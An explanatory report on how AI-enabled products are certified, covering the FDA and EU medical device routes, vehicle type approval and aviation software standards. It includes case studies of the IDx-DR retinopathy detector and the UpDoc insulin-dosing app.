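# Certifying AI in Medical Devices, Machinery, Aircraft and Cars

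## How products are certified, and what AI changes

Certification is the formal step that lets a maker sell a product capable of injuring people. Pacemakers, airliners, industrial presses and cars are each certified under the law of their own sector. The word covers several legally distinct acts: a regulator's clearance or approval, the CE marking on goods sold in the European Union, the type approval of a vehicle, and in some cases only the maker's own declaration. Most of these arrangements took shape before makers began to use machine learning, which fits a model to example data instead of writing its rules by hand. Such models now read scans, suggest drug doses and steer cars. They reach the market mostly through the older routes, with adjustments that regulators are still working out.

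### From intended use to recall

Certification starts with a statement of the product's intended use: what it is for, on whom, and in what setting. A scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, but a label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" creates a more specialised indication, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guide *Classify Your Medical Device*. The wording matters even more for software, because whether device law covers a program can depend on what its maker offers it for. Software that only stores or displays certain patient data, for example, falls outside the US definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in the original 2017 text on EUR-Lex, forbids makers from suggesting uses beyond the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

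A product's class depends on its intended use and risk. FDA sorts about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, and the class largely determines what the maker must file. Roughly three quarters of the types in Class I, the lowest-risk class, need no premarket notification. Most Class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and Class III generally requires premarket approval with clinical evidence. Aviation engineers classify each function by the consequences of its failure. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a flight-control function must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour.

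The maker then assembles the evidence the EU regulation requires: a risk-management system, a technical file and a clinical evaluation, which is a planned and continuing analysis of clinical data on the device. If the device conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the device meets the requirements the standard covers. Demonstrating that the device meets the law's requirements is called conformity assessment. After completing it, the maker signs a declaration, affixes the CE marking, and keeps the file for at least ten years after the last unit goes on sale, or fifteen for implants.

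A maker's duties continue after the sale. Post-market surveillance is the maker's systematic collection and review of experience with its devices in use, so that it can see early when something needs correcting. Market surveillance is a separate term for the checks that public authorities carry out. The EU definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions that led to death or serious harm and those that might have. The EUR-Lex text defines a recall as a measure to get the device back from its end user, which suits an infusion pump better than a program. A maker that finds a fault in an algorithm will normally send out a corrected version. Under EU rules, this can count as a field safety corrective action, a wider category that covers steps to reduce the risk of a serious incident with devices already on the market.

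### Who decides

Countries and sectors differ most in who reviews the evidence, and when. In the United States, a public regulator, the FDA, reviews a medical device maker's submission before sale and can refuse it. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service, most of them through 510(k) and the majority in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The Federal Aviation Administration in the US and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise approve aircraft designs before they enter service.

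Medical devices in Europe need no such authorisation from a regulator, but medium- and high-risk devices undergo a conformity assessment that involves a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The European Commission (2012) described this arrangement under the directives then in force, when there were around 80 notified bodies, and the 2017 regulation kept it. A notified body audits the maker's quality management system, reviews its risk and software files and assesses its clinical evaluation, according to EUPATI's patient-education resource *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*. The maker may choose any notified body in the EU and pays its fees, which gives the body a commercial interest in the client. As a safeguard, the authorities of three member states jointly evaluate a body before it can start work, according to *Designation of notified bodies*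 from Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency.

Cars in Europe need type approval, which an authority grants for a type of vehicle after a technical service tests samples. *What is Vehicle Type Approval?*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, says the authority cannot issue the approval unless the maker also shows that later production will keep matching the samples. The approval covers only the specification on record, and other member states accept it, according to an older guide from the same agency. The EU procedure used to concentrate on prototypes, but Regulation 2018/858 added regular spot checks on vehicles already on the market, according to the VDA, the German car industry's association. Japan has a similar system. *Road Vehicles Law*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, says the transport minister designates each vehicle type as meeting the safety rules. Officials review the quality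 system, the documents and an actual vehicle, and the maker then inspects each finished car itself, according to an outline on the International Transport Forum site.

In the United States, car makers certify their own products. Federal law requires them to declare that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020) describes as a minimum threshold of performance. The agency does not approve vehicles beforehand. Its compliance office buys new cars from dealerships and sends them to contract laboratories for testing, under a programme that began in 1968 (NHTSA, *OVSC Mission*). If a car appears to fail, the agency opens an investigation in which the maker can examine the car and question the laboratory's staff. If the maker still announces no recall, the agency can hold a public hearing and issue a final decision of noncompliance.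 However, makers can certify only against existing standards. Those on the office's 2013 list cover brakes, tyres, lamps, seat belts, fuel tanks and the like, and none tests how well software drives.

These are all sectoral rules, each written for one kind of product. Horizontal rules apply to a technology or a risk in any sector. The main example for AI is the EU AI Act, which applies its full set of safety requirements only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. A program that reads chest X-rays is a medical device under sectoral law and an AI system under horizontal law, so its maker has to work out how the two sets of duties combine.

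### Behaviour that comes from data

Conventional safety-critical software begins with written requirements. Engineers turn each requirement into a design and then into code, and they keep records that let an assessor trace requirements to code and back. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, depends on this traceability. Machine learning breaks it. Engineers collect examples and choose a model structure, and a training procedure then adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the examples well enough. No passage of code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in haze". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an EASA study: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

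The same paper also treats neural networks as non-deterministic, so that repeating a test proves little, but this seems too strong for most models now in certified products. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes non-generative models as generally reproducible, even where nobody can fully explain them. A fixed image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image. However, an assessor loses a reason to believe that good answers on the test images will carry over to other images.

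Testing alone cannot make up for the loss at the highest level of risk. If a system has a constant failure rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the one-in-a-billion figure, which is used in aviation, as proof that complex systems can have verifiable numerical thresholds, and argues that AI regulation lacks them. But the figure applies to the aircraft system as a whole. For the software inside it, DO-178C prescribes degrees of rigour in development, which depend heavily on traceability.

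Aviation standards also require documents at the end of each development phase, whereas machine-learning teams repeat a cycle of data, training and testing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) calls this mismatch a recurring challenge. It cites a systematic review of possible remedies, including mathematical proofs about a network's outputs, monitors that run alongside the network, and designs for the surrounding system that limit what the network can do. Each met only some of the certification objectives, and no single method was sufficient at every level of criticality.

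### Accuracy depends on the population

Since nobody can check a trained model line by line, the case for certifying it depends heavily on measured accuracy. Medicine mainly uses two measures: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. The invented figures below describe 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

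| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No disease | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and specificity is 810 out of 900, or 90%. A doctor looking at a flagged patient wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient is ill. That is the positive predictive value: 80 of the 170 flagged patients, or 47%. It depends on how common the disease is:

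PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the same test flags 8 of them along with 99 healthy people. Its positive predictive value drops to about 7%, meaning that more than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the software, its sensitivity and its specificity have not changed.

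Sensitivity and specificity also change in practice. A hospital may have different scanners, or patients whose disease is at an earlier stage than in the training data. Performance drift is a change in a model's accuracy over time as its surroundings or the software change. FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics and data inputs among the causes, and adds that user behaviour and new clinical guidelines can also have an effect. It notes that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. These tests give a baseline, but they are not designed to predict how a device will perform as conditions in a hospital change.

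### Locked and changing models

The maker of a locked model freezes the weights before release and changes them only by shipping a new version. A changing model, often called adaptive, keeps adjusting based on the data it receives in use. Many products fall between the two, with a locked model that the maker retrains and replaces every few months.

Locking a model suits US regulators because device review evaluates a product at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A change may require a new 510(k) or a supplement to the original approval, which slows teams that retrain often. To address this, FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019. The maker describes in advance what it intends to modify and how it will assess each modification, and changes within the authorised plan then need no new submission. Congress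 made these plans part of US law in 2022, and FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI devices in August 2025.

Change plans cover changes to the product, but performance can also drift because of changes outside it, and a locked model cannot adjust. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out a gap in the US quality rules: a design change after release triggers new verification, but performance can decline without a design change. Whether FDA needs new powers to deal with this is still disputed. Congress has told the agency to report on whether its authority over performance after deployment is sufficient. According to the Congressional Research Service, some stakeholders hold that existing law is flexible enough.

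### Open-ended inputs and outputs

Generative models, which produce text or images instead of a score or a label, complicate the first step of certification, defining the intended use. They accept free text, so a user can present a combination of facts that nobody tried during development. They may also give different answers to the same question, and some answers are false but plausible. FDA observed that uncertainty about the limits of a model's output makes it hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use, and that without those bounds it is hard to assign a risk class or decide which requirements apply.

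AI also changes the supply chain, because a device maker often builds on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained and may update on its own schedule. By June 2026 FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service, though in March it had given a breakthrough designation to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI.

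In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither guidance nor policy. Under the approach it describes, FDA would grade a software function by how far it directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Evaluation before sale would consist of benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions, which FDA said when announcing the paper borrows from the way doctors qualify. The device maker would be responsible for the finished product, including the foundation model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that FDA asked how makers could use contracts or technical controls to detect and respond to another company's model updates.

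The paper's most consequential question is probably whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts that it will, since the agency has long had guidance allowing a version of this trade and has been reluctant to use it. She also raises the more basic problem that a test's acceptance criteria should follow from the design requirements, but the paper does not explain how a maker should write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include draft advice on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Another priority is to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices of every kind over their lifecycle, which had been in draft since January 2025.

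## An eye-disease detector that works without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and treatment works best early. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye examinations, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the schedule. IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, moves the examination to the primary-care clinic. A staff member photographs the retinas, and software decides whether the patient needs a specialist, without needing a clinician to read the images. FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, the first time it had let a diagnostic AI work this way in any field of medicine.

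The clinic takes two photographs of each eye with one specified camera, the Topcon NW400, and sends them to the maker's server. One algorithm checks focus, exposure and aim, so that the operator can retake photographs while the patient is still in the chair. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, then look for particular kinds of damage, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another model combines their outputs into one result per patient. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), that result is either a referral for "more than mild" retinopathy or a negative with advice to rescreen in 12 months.

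### The 2017 trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the authorisation. Ten primary-care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the camera after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's answer, and the trial treated their majority verdict as the correct answer, or reference standard.

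IDx, the company that developed the software, paid for the trial. To limit its influence, an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the images and results until the data were final.

Complete results were available for 819 people. The software caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After a statistical correction, the headline figures were a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The correction was needed because, partway through the study, recruiters began seeking out people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. They recruited 319 of the 819 this way. The paper nevertheless describes the sample as representative and gives the prevalence of more than mild retinopathy as about 24%, although it was 19% among the 500 people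 the practices recruited in the ordinary way.

That difference affects how likely a referred patient is to have the disease. In the trial, 73% of the people the software flagged had it. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the formula in the previous section gives a positive predictive value of about 51%.

The paper reports that sensitivity exceeded a goal of 85%, which is true of the point estimate, but the confidence interval extends below 85%. The trial formally tested whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, and both were comfortably above those thresholds. Forty participants had no usable reference grade. When the researchers assumed that the software was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, both still above the thresholds.

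An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop partly to novice photographers, less selected patients and a tougher reference standard, since the Wisconsin readers could see parts of the retina that the software could not. Some of the drop is probably a real loss of accuracy between laboratory and clinic, but the change in standard makes it hard to tell how much. The paper cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, and this trial did not test doctors against the software.

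The software missed mostly milder cases, and it flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy. It was weaker on other conditions, as expected, because it looks for only one disease. It did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. An eye doctor would normally have checked for that during the same visit.

### What FDA authorised

IDx filed its De Novo request on 12 January 2018, and FDA granted it 89 days later. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the agency's decision summary, FDA judged that the main risk was a false negative, which could delay treatment. It accepted this risk because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a repeat screening could still catch it, and because patients should see an eye doctor every year anyway. The second reason is weak, because the case for the product is that many patients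 skip those visits.

A De Novo decision authorises one product and creates a new type of device, in this case the Class II "retinal diagnostic software device". The type's legal definition mentions an "adaptive algorithm", although the software in the trial was locked. FDA also wrote special controls, which every product of this type must meet in addition to the general rules for all devices. eCFR's *Title 21* has the current text, which entered the federal regulations in January 2022.

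The controls require a hazard analysis and full documentation of the software, including how the camera affects performance and how the maker handles security flaws. The maker must also test the device under the expected conditions of use and report its sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values, with confidence intervals. The clinical data must also show how much results vary between users and cameras. To meet this last requirement, IDx imaged 24 people ten times each, with different operators and two cameras, and the result stayed the same for 23 of them.

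Because the operator can spoil the result, the maker must supply a training programme and test whether it works. The label must warn that the product does not screen for other diseases and that follow-up care is critical. The maker also needs a protocol defining which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. IDx's protocol required a new submission for such changes, an approach that resembled the later predetermined change control plan.

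None of the controls sets a minimum accuracy. They specify what a maker must measure, and FDA judges whether the results are good enough.

### Results in ordinary clinics

The least favorable recent evidence comes from Germany. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used the software on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital between 2020 and 2021. Only 63.4% got a result. Staff could not obtain images from 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. The software's grade matched an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of graded cases, was too severe in 41.0% and was too mild in 4.8%.

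The German version sorts patients into four grades of severity, so calling a healthy eye mildly diseased counts as an error, whereas the US version reports both healthy and mildly diseased eyes as negative. The German researchers also gave no dilating eye drops, because screening has to work without an ophthalmologist at hand and the drops can endanger patients prone to a sudden form of glaucoma. To imitate a busy clinic, they allowed no second attempt once the software had rejected a set of images. The US trial allowed repeated attempts and then drops, which 23.6% of participants needed. Eventually 96% of participants got a result, but only 64.7% completed the imaging on the first attempt, very close to the German figure. The trial's high success rate therefore depended on the retries and the drops, and a clinic that omits them should expect many more failures. One medical student in the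 German study also improved with practice, from 46.9% unusable images on the first day to none on the fourth.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the reference doctors define disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch validation of IDx-DR on images from people with type 2 diabetes. The system's sensitivity for retinopathy that needs referral was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. Specificity was similar under both, at 84% and 86%.

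The evidence that the product gets more people examined is stronger. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that offered young people the AI examination during a diabetes appointment. All of them completed it, compared with 22% of those who received a conventional referral and education, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026). Of those with an abnormal result, 64% then saw an eye-care provider. Some of the trial's authors worked for the device maker, and the participants were younger than the adults for whom FDA authorised the product, but the difference in completed examinations is too large for either fact to explain.

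*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports a similar result from a non-randomised US study that combined IDx-DR with human graders. Within three months, 99 of 279 patients attended follow-up, against 14 of 117 in the comparison group. These studies measured attendance. Finding out whether fewer patients lose their sight would be harder and take years of follow-up.

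### Three routes to the US market

IDx had to use the De Novo route because no comparable product existed. In a De Novo request, the maker argues that general controls, with special controls if necessary, are enough to make its device reasonably safe and effective. If FDA agrees, it writes the classification and the controls, and the product can serve as a predicate for others. FDA still uses this process for new types of AI device. In June 2026, FDA (2026) published a Class II classification order for machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images and has a predetermined change control plan.

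The next maker can use the 510(k) route. It picks a legally marketed device as the predicate and shows that its new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety or effectiveness question, and supply data showing that the new device performs as well as it should. FDA then decides whether the two devices are substantially equivalent. If they are, the maker can sell the new device, but FDA's decision does not certify that the maker complies with every other rule, such as those on adverse-event reporting and manufacturing quality.

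Premarket approval, the route for Class III devices, depends entirely on the maker's own clinical evidence because there is no predicate device to compare against. Few AI products take this route, since FDA has put most of them in Class II.

Seven 510(k) clearances have followed IDx-DR within its device type, according to Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*. Four were for new versions of products already on the market. The other three were for new competitors, bringing the total to four products, including IDx-DR. Innolitics' *EyeArt* and *AEYE-DS* reproduce the files for two of the competitors, and FDA (2026) published the file for the third, iPredict-DR, in July.

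| Product | Authorised | Route | People analysed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | April 2018 | De Novo | 819 | 87% | 91% |
| EyeArt | August 2020 | 510(k) | 655 | 93–100% | 85–92% |
| AEYE-DS | November 2022 | 510(k) | 462 | 93% | 91% |
| iPredict-DR | July 2026 | 510(k) | 871 | 86% | 92% |

All three competitors named IDx-DR as the predicate and ran a prospective trial against expert reading-centre grades. The columns cannot be used to rank the devices, because the patients and methods differed. EyeArt's ranges cover several groups of participants, and the AEYE-DS sensitivity was measured in only 57 people with the disease. Devices could also differ in meaningful ways and still count as equivalent. EyeArt reports results for each eye separately and has a second output for vision-threatening disease, which IDx-DR did not have in the United States.

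### What goes into a submission

The iPredict-DR file is a good example of what an AI maker now submits. It begins by stating the intended use and describing the system, then compares the product's inputs, outputs, users, camera and workflow with those of IDx-DR. The maker, iHealthScreen, documented its software testing and hazard analysis, and its security work included a threat model and penetration tests. The company also tested whether clinic staff could follow the instructions. The clinical section gives the participants' age, sex, race, type of diabetes and blood-sugar levels, and then the accuracy results.

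A repeatability study found 95% agreement when the same operator photographed an eye twice and 91% across three operators, both above the 80% threshold iHealthScreen had set. The figure for IDx-DR was 99.6%, but it excluded images of insufficient quality and was calculated per patient instead of per eye, so the results are not directly comparable.

The public summary describes the algorithm's training data only as "extensive datasets". It also lists the same grade of mild retinopathy under both the healthy and the diseased reference categories, presumably by mistake.

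FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that makers provide more information. They would explain where their training and test data came from and how they kept the two apart, report performance for relevant subgroups of patients, and, where it helps control risk, describe how they will monitor performance after release. The draft also suggests a short public "model card" summarising the model and its limits. It is not binding, and finalising it is one of FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

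Once a product is on the market, the next submission can be much simpler. For EyeArt's 2023 update, Eyenuk ran the new software on images from its original trial, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*. This is a sensible way to compare two versions because the patients and reference grades stay the same, but it cannot show whether cameras, operators or patients have changed since the trial.

Makers of AI devices regularly seek FDA clearance for updates. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 84 AI devices cleared by 510(k) in that quarter and two De Novos. Twelve of the clearances were Special 510(k)s, a shorter form for changes to a maker's own device, and some of those changes affected the model's outputs or the patients it covers.

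### FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised. As of the 4 September 2026 update, it had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). An analysis of the list to the end of 2025 found that 1,376 of 1,430 devices, or 96%, had come through 510(k), as AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports. In an earlier version with 1,247 entries, Lenz (2025) counted 36 De Novos and 16 premarket approvals in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

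The FDA authorised fewer than two AI devices a year on average between 1995 and 2014, and 331 in 2025. Growth has been uneven across specialties, and by the end of 2025 pathology had nine devices and psychiatry had none. About two thirds of the 740 companies on the FDA's list had only one device.

FDA acknowledges that the list is incomplete. The agency compiles it from product codes and from terms in the published summaries, so it can miss a device whose summary does not mention AI. FDA adds devices without a published summary in a later update, according to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, and MedTech Dive notes that the agency sometimes adds older devices. Yearly totals can therefore rise after the year has ended. The list also counts authorisations, so one product can appear several times.

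### Does equivalence let weak evidence through?

Critics of the 510(k) route argue that a maker can reach the market by showing that its product resembles an older one, with little proof that it works on patients. They can point to the published device summaries. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed 903 devices. The summaries of 505 (56%) reported a clinical performance study, while those of another 218 stated that there had been none. Only 41 of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the test before collecting the data, and 12 were randomised. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found prospective data for 53, under 8%. It also found that 95% of the summaries lacked demographic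 information about the patients.

Both teams counted only what makers had published. FDA reviewers see a much larger file, which may include some of the missing studies. That is a fair defence of the reviewers, but it does not help a hospital deciding whether to buy the product, because the hospital has only the summary.

The better defence of 510(k) is that many of these products do not need a trial like IDx-DR's. For example, a program might measure the volume of an organ on a CT scan, with a radiologist checking the outline before using the number. What matters most is that the measurement is right, and a well-chosen set of stored scans from several hospitals is enough to test that. A prospective trial would cost far more and might add little. Some stakeholders take this argument further. The Congressional Research Service notes that existing law lets FDA exempt a Class II device type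 from premarket notification, and that such exemptions had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device.

This defence works best when the image already exists and an expert checks the output. It is weaker for software that sets the order in which doctors see patients, because a missed case may wait for hours before anyone looks. It is weaker still for software that nobody checks. It also assumes that the stored scans resemble those of the hospital that buys the program, and buyers cannot easily tell whether they do if the summary has no demographic data. Some researchers have linked missing validation to later recalls.

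The retinal products suggest that the 510(k) route is not the main problem, since all three competitors used it and all three ran a prospective trial. Eyenuk had planned its trial for a De Novo request, before there was any predicate, so the special controls don't explain that trial. But AEYE Health began enrolling patients in October 2020, more than two years after IDx-DR's authorisation, and it still tested novice operators against an independent reading centre. The special controls required clinical data under the expected conditions of use, and a company could not meet that requirement by citing IDx-DR's results.

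The amount of evidence in a 510(k) therefore seems to depend largely on the controls FDA wrote for the device type and on how firmly its reviewers apply them. Even under strict controls, devices of the same type can face different accuracy goals if the controls set no minimum. AEYE Health had to show with statistical confidence that its device's sensitivity was above 82%, while IDx had to show only that its device's was above 75%. The lower end of IDx's confidence interval was 81.8%, which would have narrowly missed the AEYE-DS goal. iPredict-DR, which FDA cleared four years later, would also have missed it, with a lower end of 80.3%.

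## An insulin adviser that talks to patients

Many people with type 2 diabetes eventually need insulin, and finding the right dose can take weeks of small adjustments. Too little leaves blood sugar high, while too much can push it dangerously low (hypoglycaemia). Normally a clinician periodically reviews the patient's readings and changes the dose. UpDoc, a prescription app from a California company of the same name, adjusts the dose between appointments. The patient speaks or types to the app and gets an instruction back. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application.

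The company calls this the first clearance of a device with a patient-facing language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots. Yet in September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both claims are defensible because UpDoc's designers separated the conversation from the dosing.

### From the clinician's plan to the next dose

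FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application behind both with a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service". In the portal, the clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar range and the rules for adjusting the dose. The clinician also sets how the app should respond to high readings, low readings and symptoms. The patient logs readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they took. The cloud application works out the next instruction from the clinician's settings.

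Suppose a patient takes 20 units a day, and the plan adds 2 units whenever the average morning reading is above 130 milligrams per decilitre. If the average is 150, the next dose is 22 units, and the same inputs always give the same dose. A safeguard limits any single change to 20%, or 4 units in this case, unless the clinician decides otherwise. The app can raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but can lower it daily. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

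If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the app may change the dose, or it may lock and tell the patient to get medical attention. It always locks if the plan does not mention the symptom. In a summary that FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, the company stresses that UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the design as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". This limits the harm a language model can do, but the software can still make errors when it converts speech into data. If a patient's reading is 80 and the software records 180, the dosing rules, even when working correctly, may raise the dose of someone whose blood sugar is already at the bottom of the target range. The 20% limit would reduce the damage from one such error.

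### Clearance without a clinical trial

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator from Hygieia. Both products belong to a Class II device type that FDA named "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", even though they calculate insulin doses. They have the same purpose and kinds of user, and with both, a clinician sets up the treatment and a program calculates the next dose. UpDoc supports 14 insulin products, compared with d-Nav's 11, and adds the symptom rules and the voice and chat interfaces.

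UpDoc's maker tested the software under IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, and tested its cybersecurity. It also ran usability studies with clinicians and with adults who had type 2 diabetes and varying experience with technology. FDA concluded that these users could complete all the critical tasks safely. The public documents do not give the number of participants or their error rates.

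Under clinical studies, FDA's reviewers wrote "not applicable", and the company wrote in its summary that it had performed no clinical testing. The clearance therefore did not rest on any trial the company may have run of its product. IDx-DR, by contrast, needed a study of 900 people. Part of that difference is justified, because a neural network's accuracy in detecting eye disease could only be measured on patients, whereas engineers can check a fixed dosing rule by feeding it inputs and comparing the results with the specification. With UpDoc, a clinician has also already chosen the treatment.

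This reasoning does not extend to the conversation, because only tests with people or recordings can establish how often the software misunderstands an accent or a rambling message with three numbers in it. FDA's reviewers may well have seen such tests in the company's software or usability files, but the public record has no figure for these errors.

### What the record says about the language model

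Neither the decision summary nor the company's public summary mentions artificial intelligence, generative AI or a language model. They refer to "voice or text-based interactions" and to an "UpDoc Agent" through which patients enter data and receive instructions. FDA's record therefore shows that the device has a conversational interface, but not what technology runs it. The claim that UpDoc uses a language model comes from outside the record, for example from IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* and from Innolitics, both companies that follow device clearances. A search of FDA's summaries for the usual generative AI terms would miss UpDoc, which may be one reason the Congressional Research Service found no authorised generative device.

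In its 2024 paper on generative devices, FDA counted a device as generative AI-enabled if generative models are "integral" to its output or function. UpDoc's models are arguably not integral, since patients can type in their readings and the dose comes from fixed rules. But UpDoc is sold as something patients talk to, so one could also argue that the models behind the conversation are integral to its function. FDA has not settled the question in the documents it published on UpDoc.

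The device FDA cleared is best described as an insulin dose calculator with a conversational front end. The clearance is a useful precedent for other companies that want to put a chat interface on fixed clinical rules, but a weak one for a chatbot that chooses the treatment, because the published review contains no assessment of a generative model's medical judgement.

### A change plan, part by part

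FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for UpDoc under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Unless such a plan covers the change, a maker must file a new 510(k) for a major change in a device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Covington notes that FDA accepted the first PCCPs as early as 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law.

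FDA's guidance calls for three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results the change must achieve before release. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

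UpDoc's plan covers changes to default settings and clinical definitions, references to insulin products, dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data. (FDA's summary refers to six categories but lists only five, and the company's summary gives the number as five.) Every change must pass all automated tests. Clinical experts review each change, and the company runs further usability studies when the risk warrants them. Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. The dosing logic must stay deterministic. The company must tell users about each change through the app, the portal and the labelling.

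The plan expressly permits the company to change how many readings go into an average, which can alter a dose. For example, a patient's target range might end at 130, and the last five morning readings, newest first, might be 120, 125, 175, 115 and 110. The average of the latest three is 140, which is above the target and could lead to a higher dose. The average of all five is 129, so the dose stays the same. In a sensible impact assessment, the company would note that a longer average is less sensitive to one odd reading but slower to reflect a real rise. It would then run the tests in its protocol, have clinicians review the new default, release the change and notify users, all without a new 510(k).

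Now suppose the company wanted the language model to suggest the dose itself, after reading everything the patient had said about meals, exercise and illness. The plan does not allow this, because the dosing would no longer be deterministic and the model, rather than the clinician's rules, would make the core clinical decision. The company would have to assess the change under the ordinary rules, and would need a new submission because the change could plainly affect safety. FDA warns in its letter that failing to file one when the law requires it would make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which are violations of federal law. Even a 510(k) might not be enough, because a dose from a generative model could raise kinds of safety question that d-Nav did not. If so, the company would have to look for another predicate or a different route.

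The boundary is less clear for dosing features. FDA's summary lists carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals and sliding scales as permitted additions. In its own summary, the company describes the same category as expanding options "within the cleared dosing logic". Carbohydrate counting adds an input and a calculation that UpDoc did not have at clearance, though d-Nav did. The two summaries do not make clear how much new logic the plan allows.

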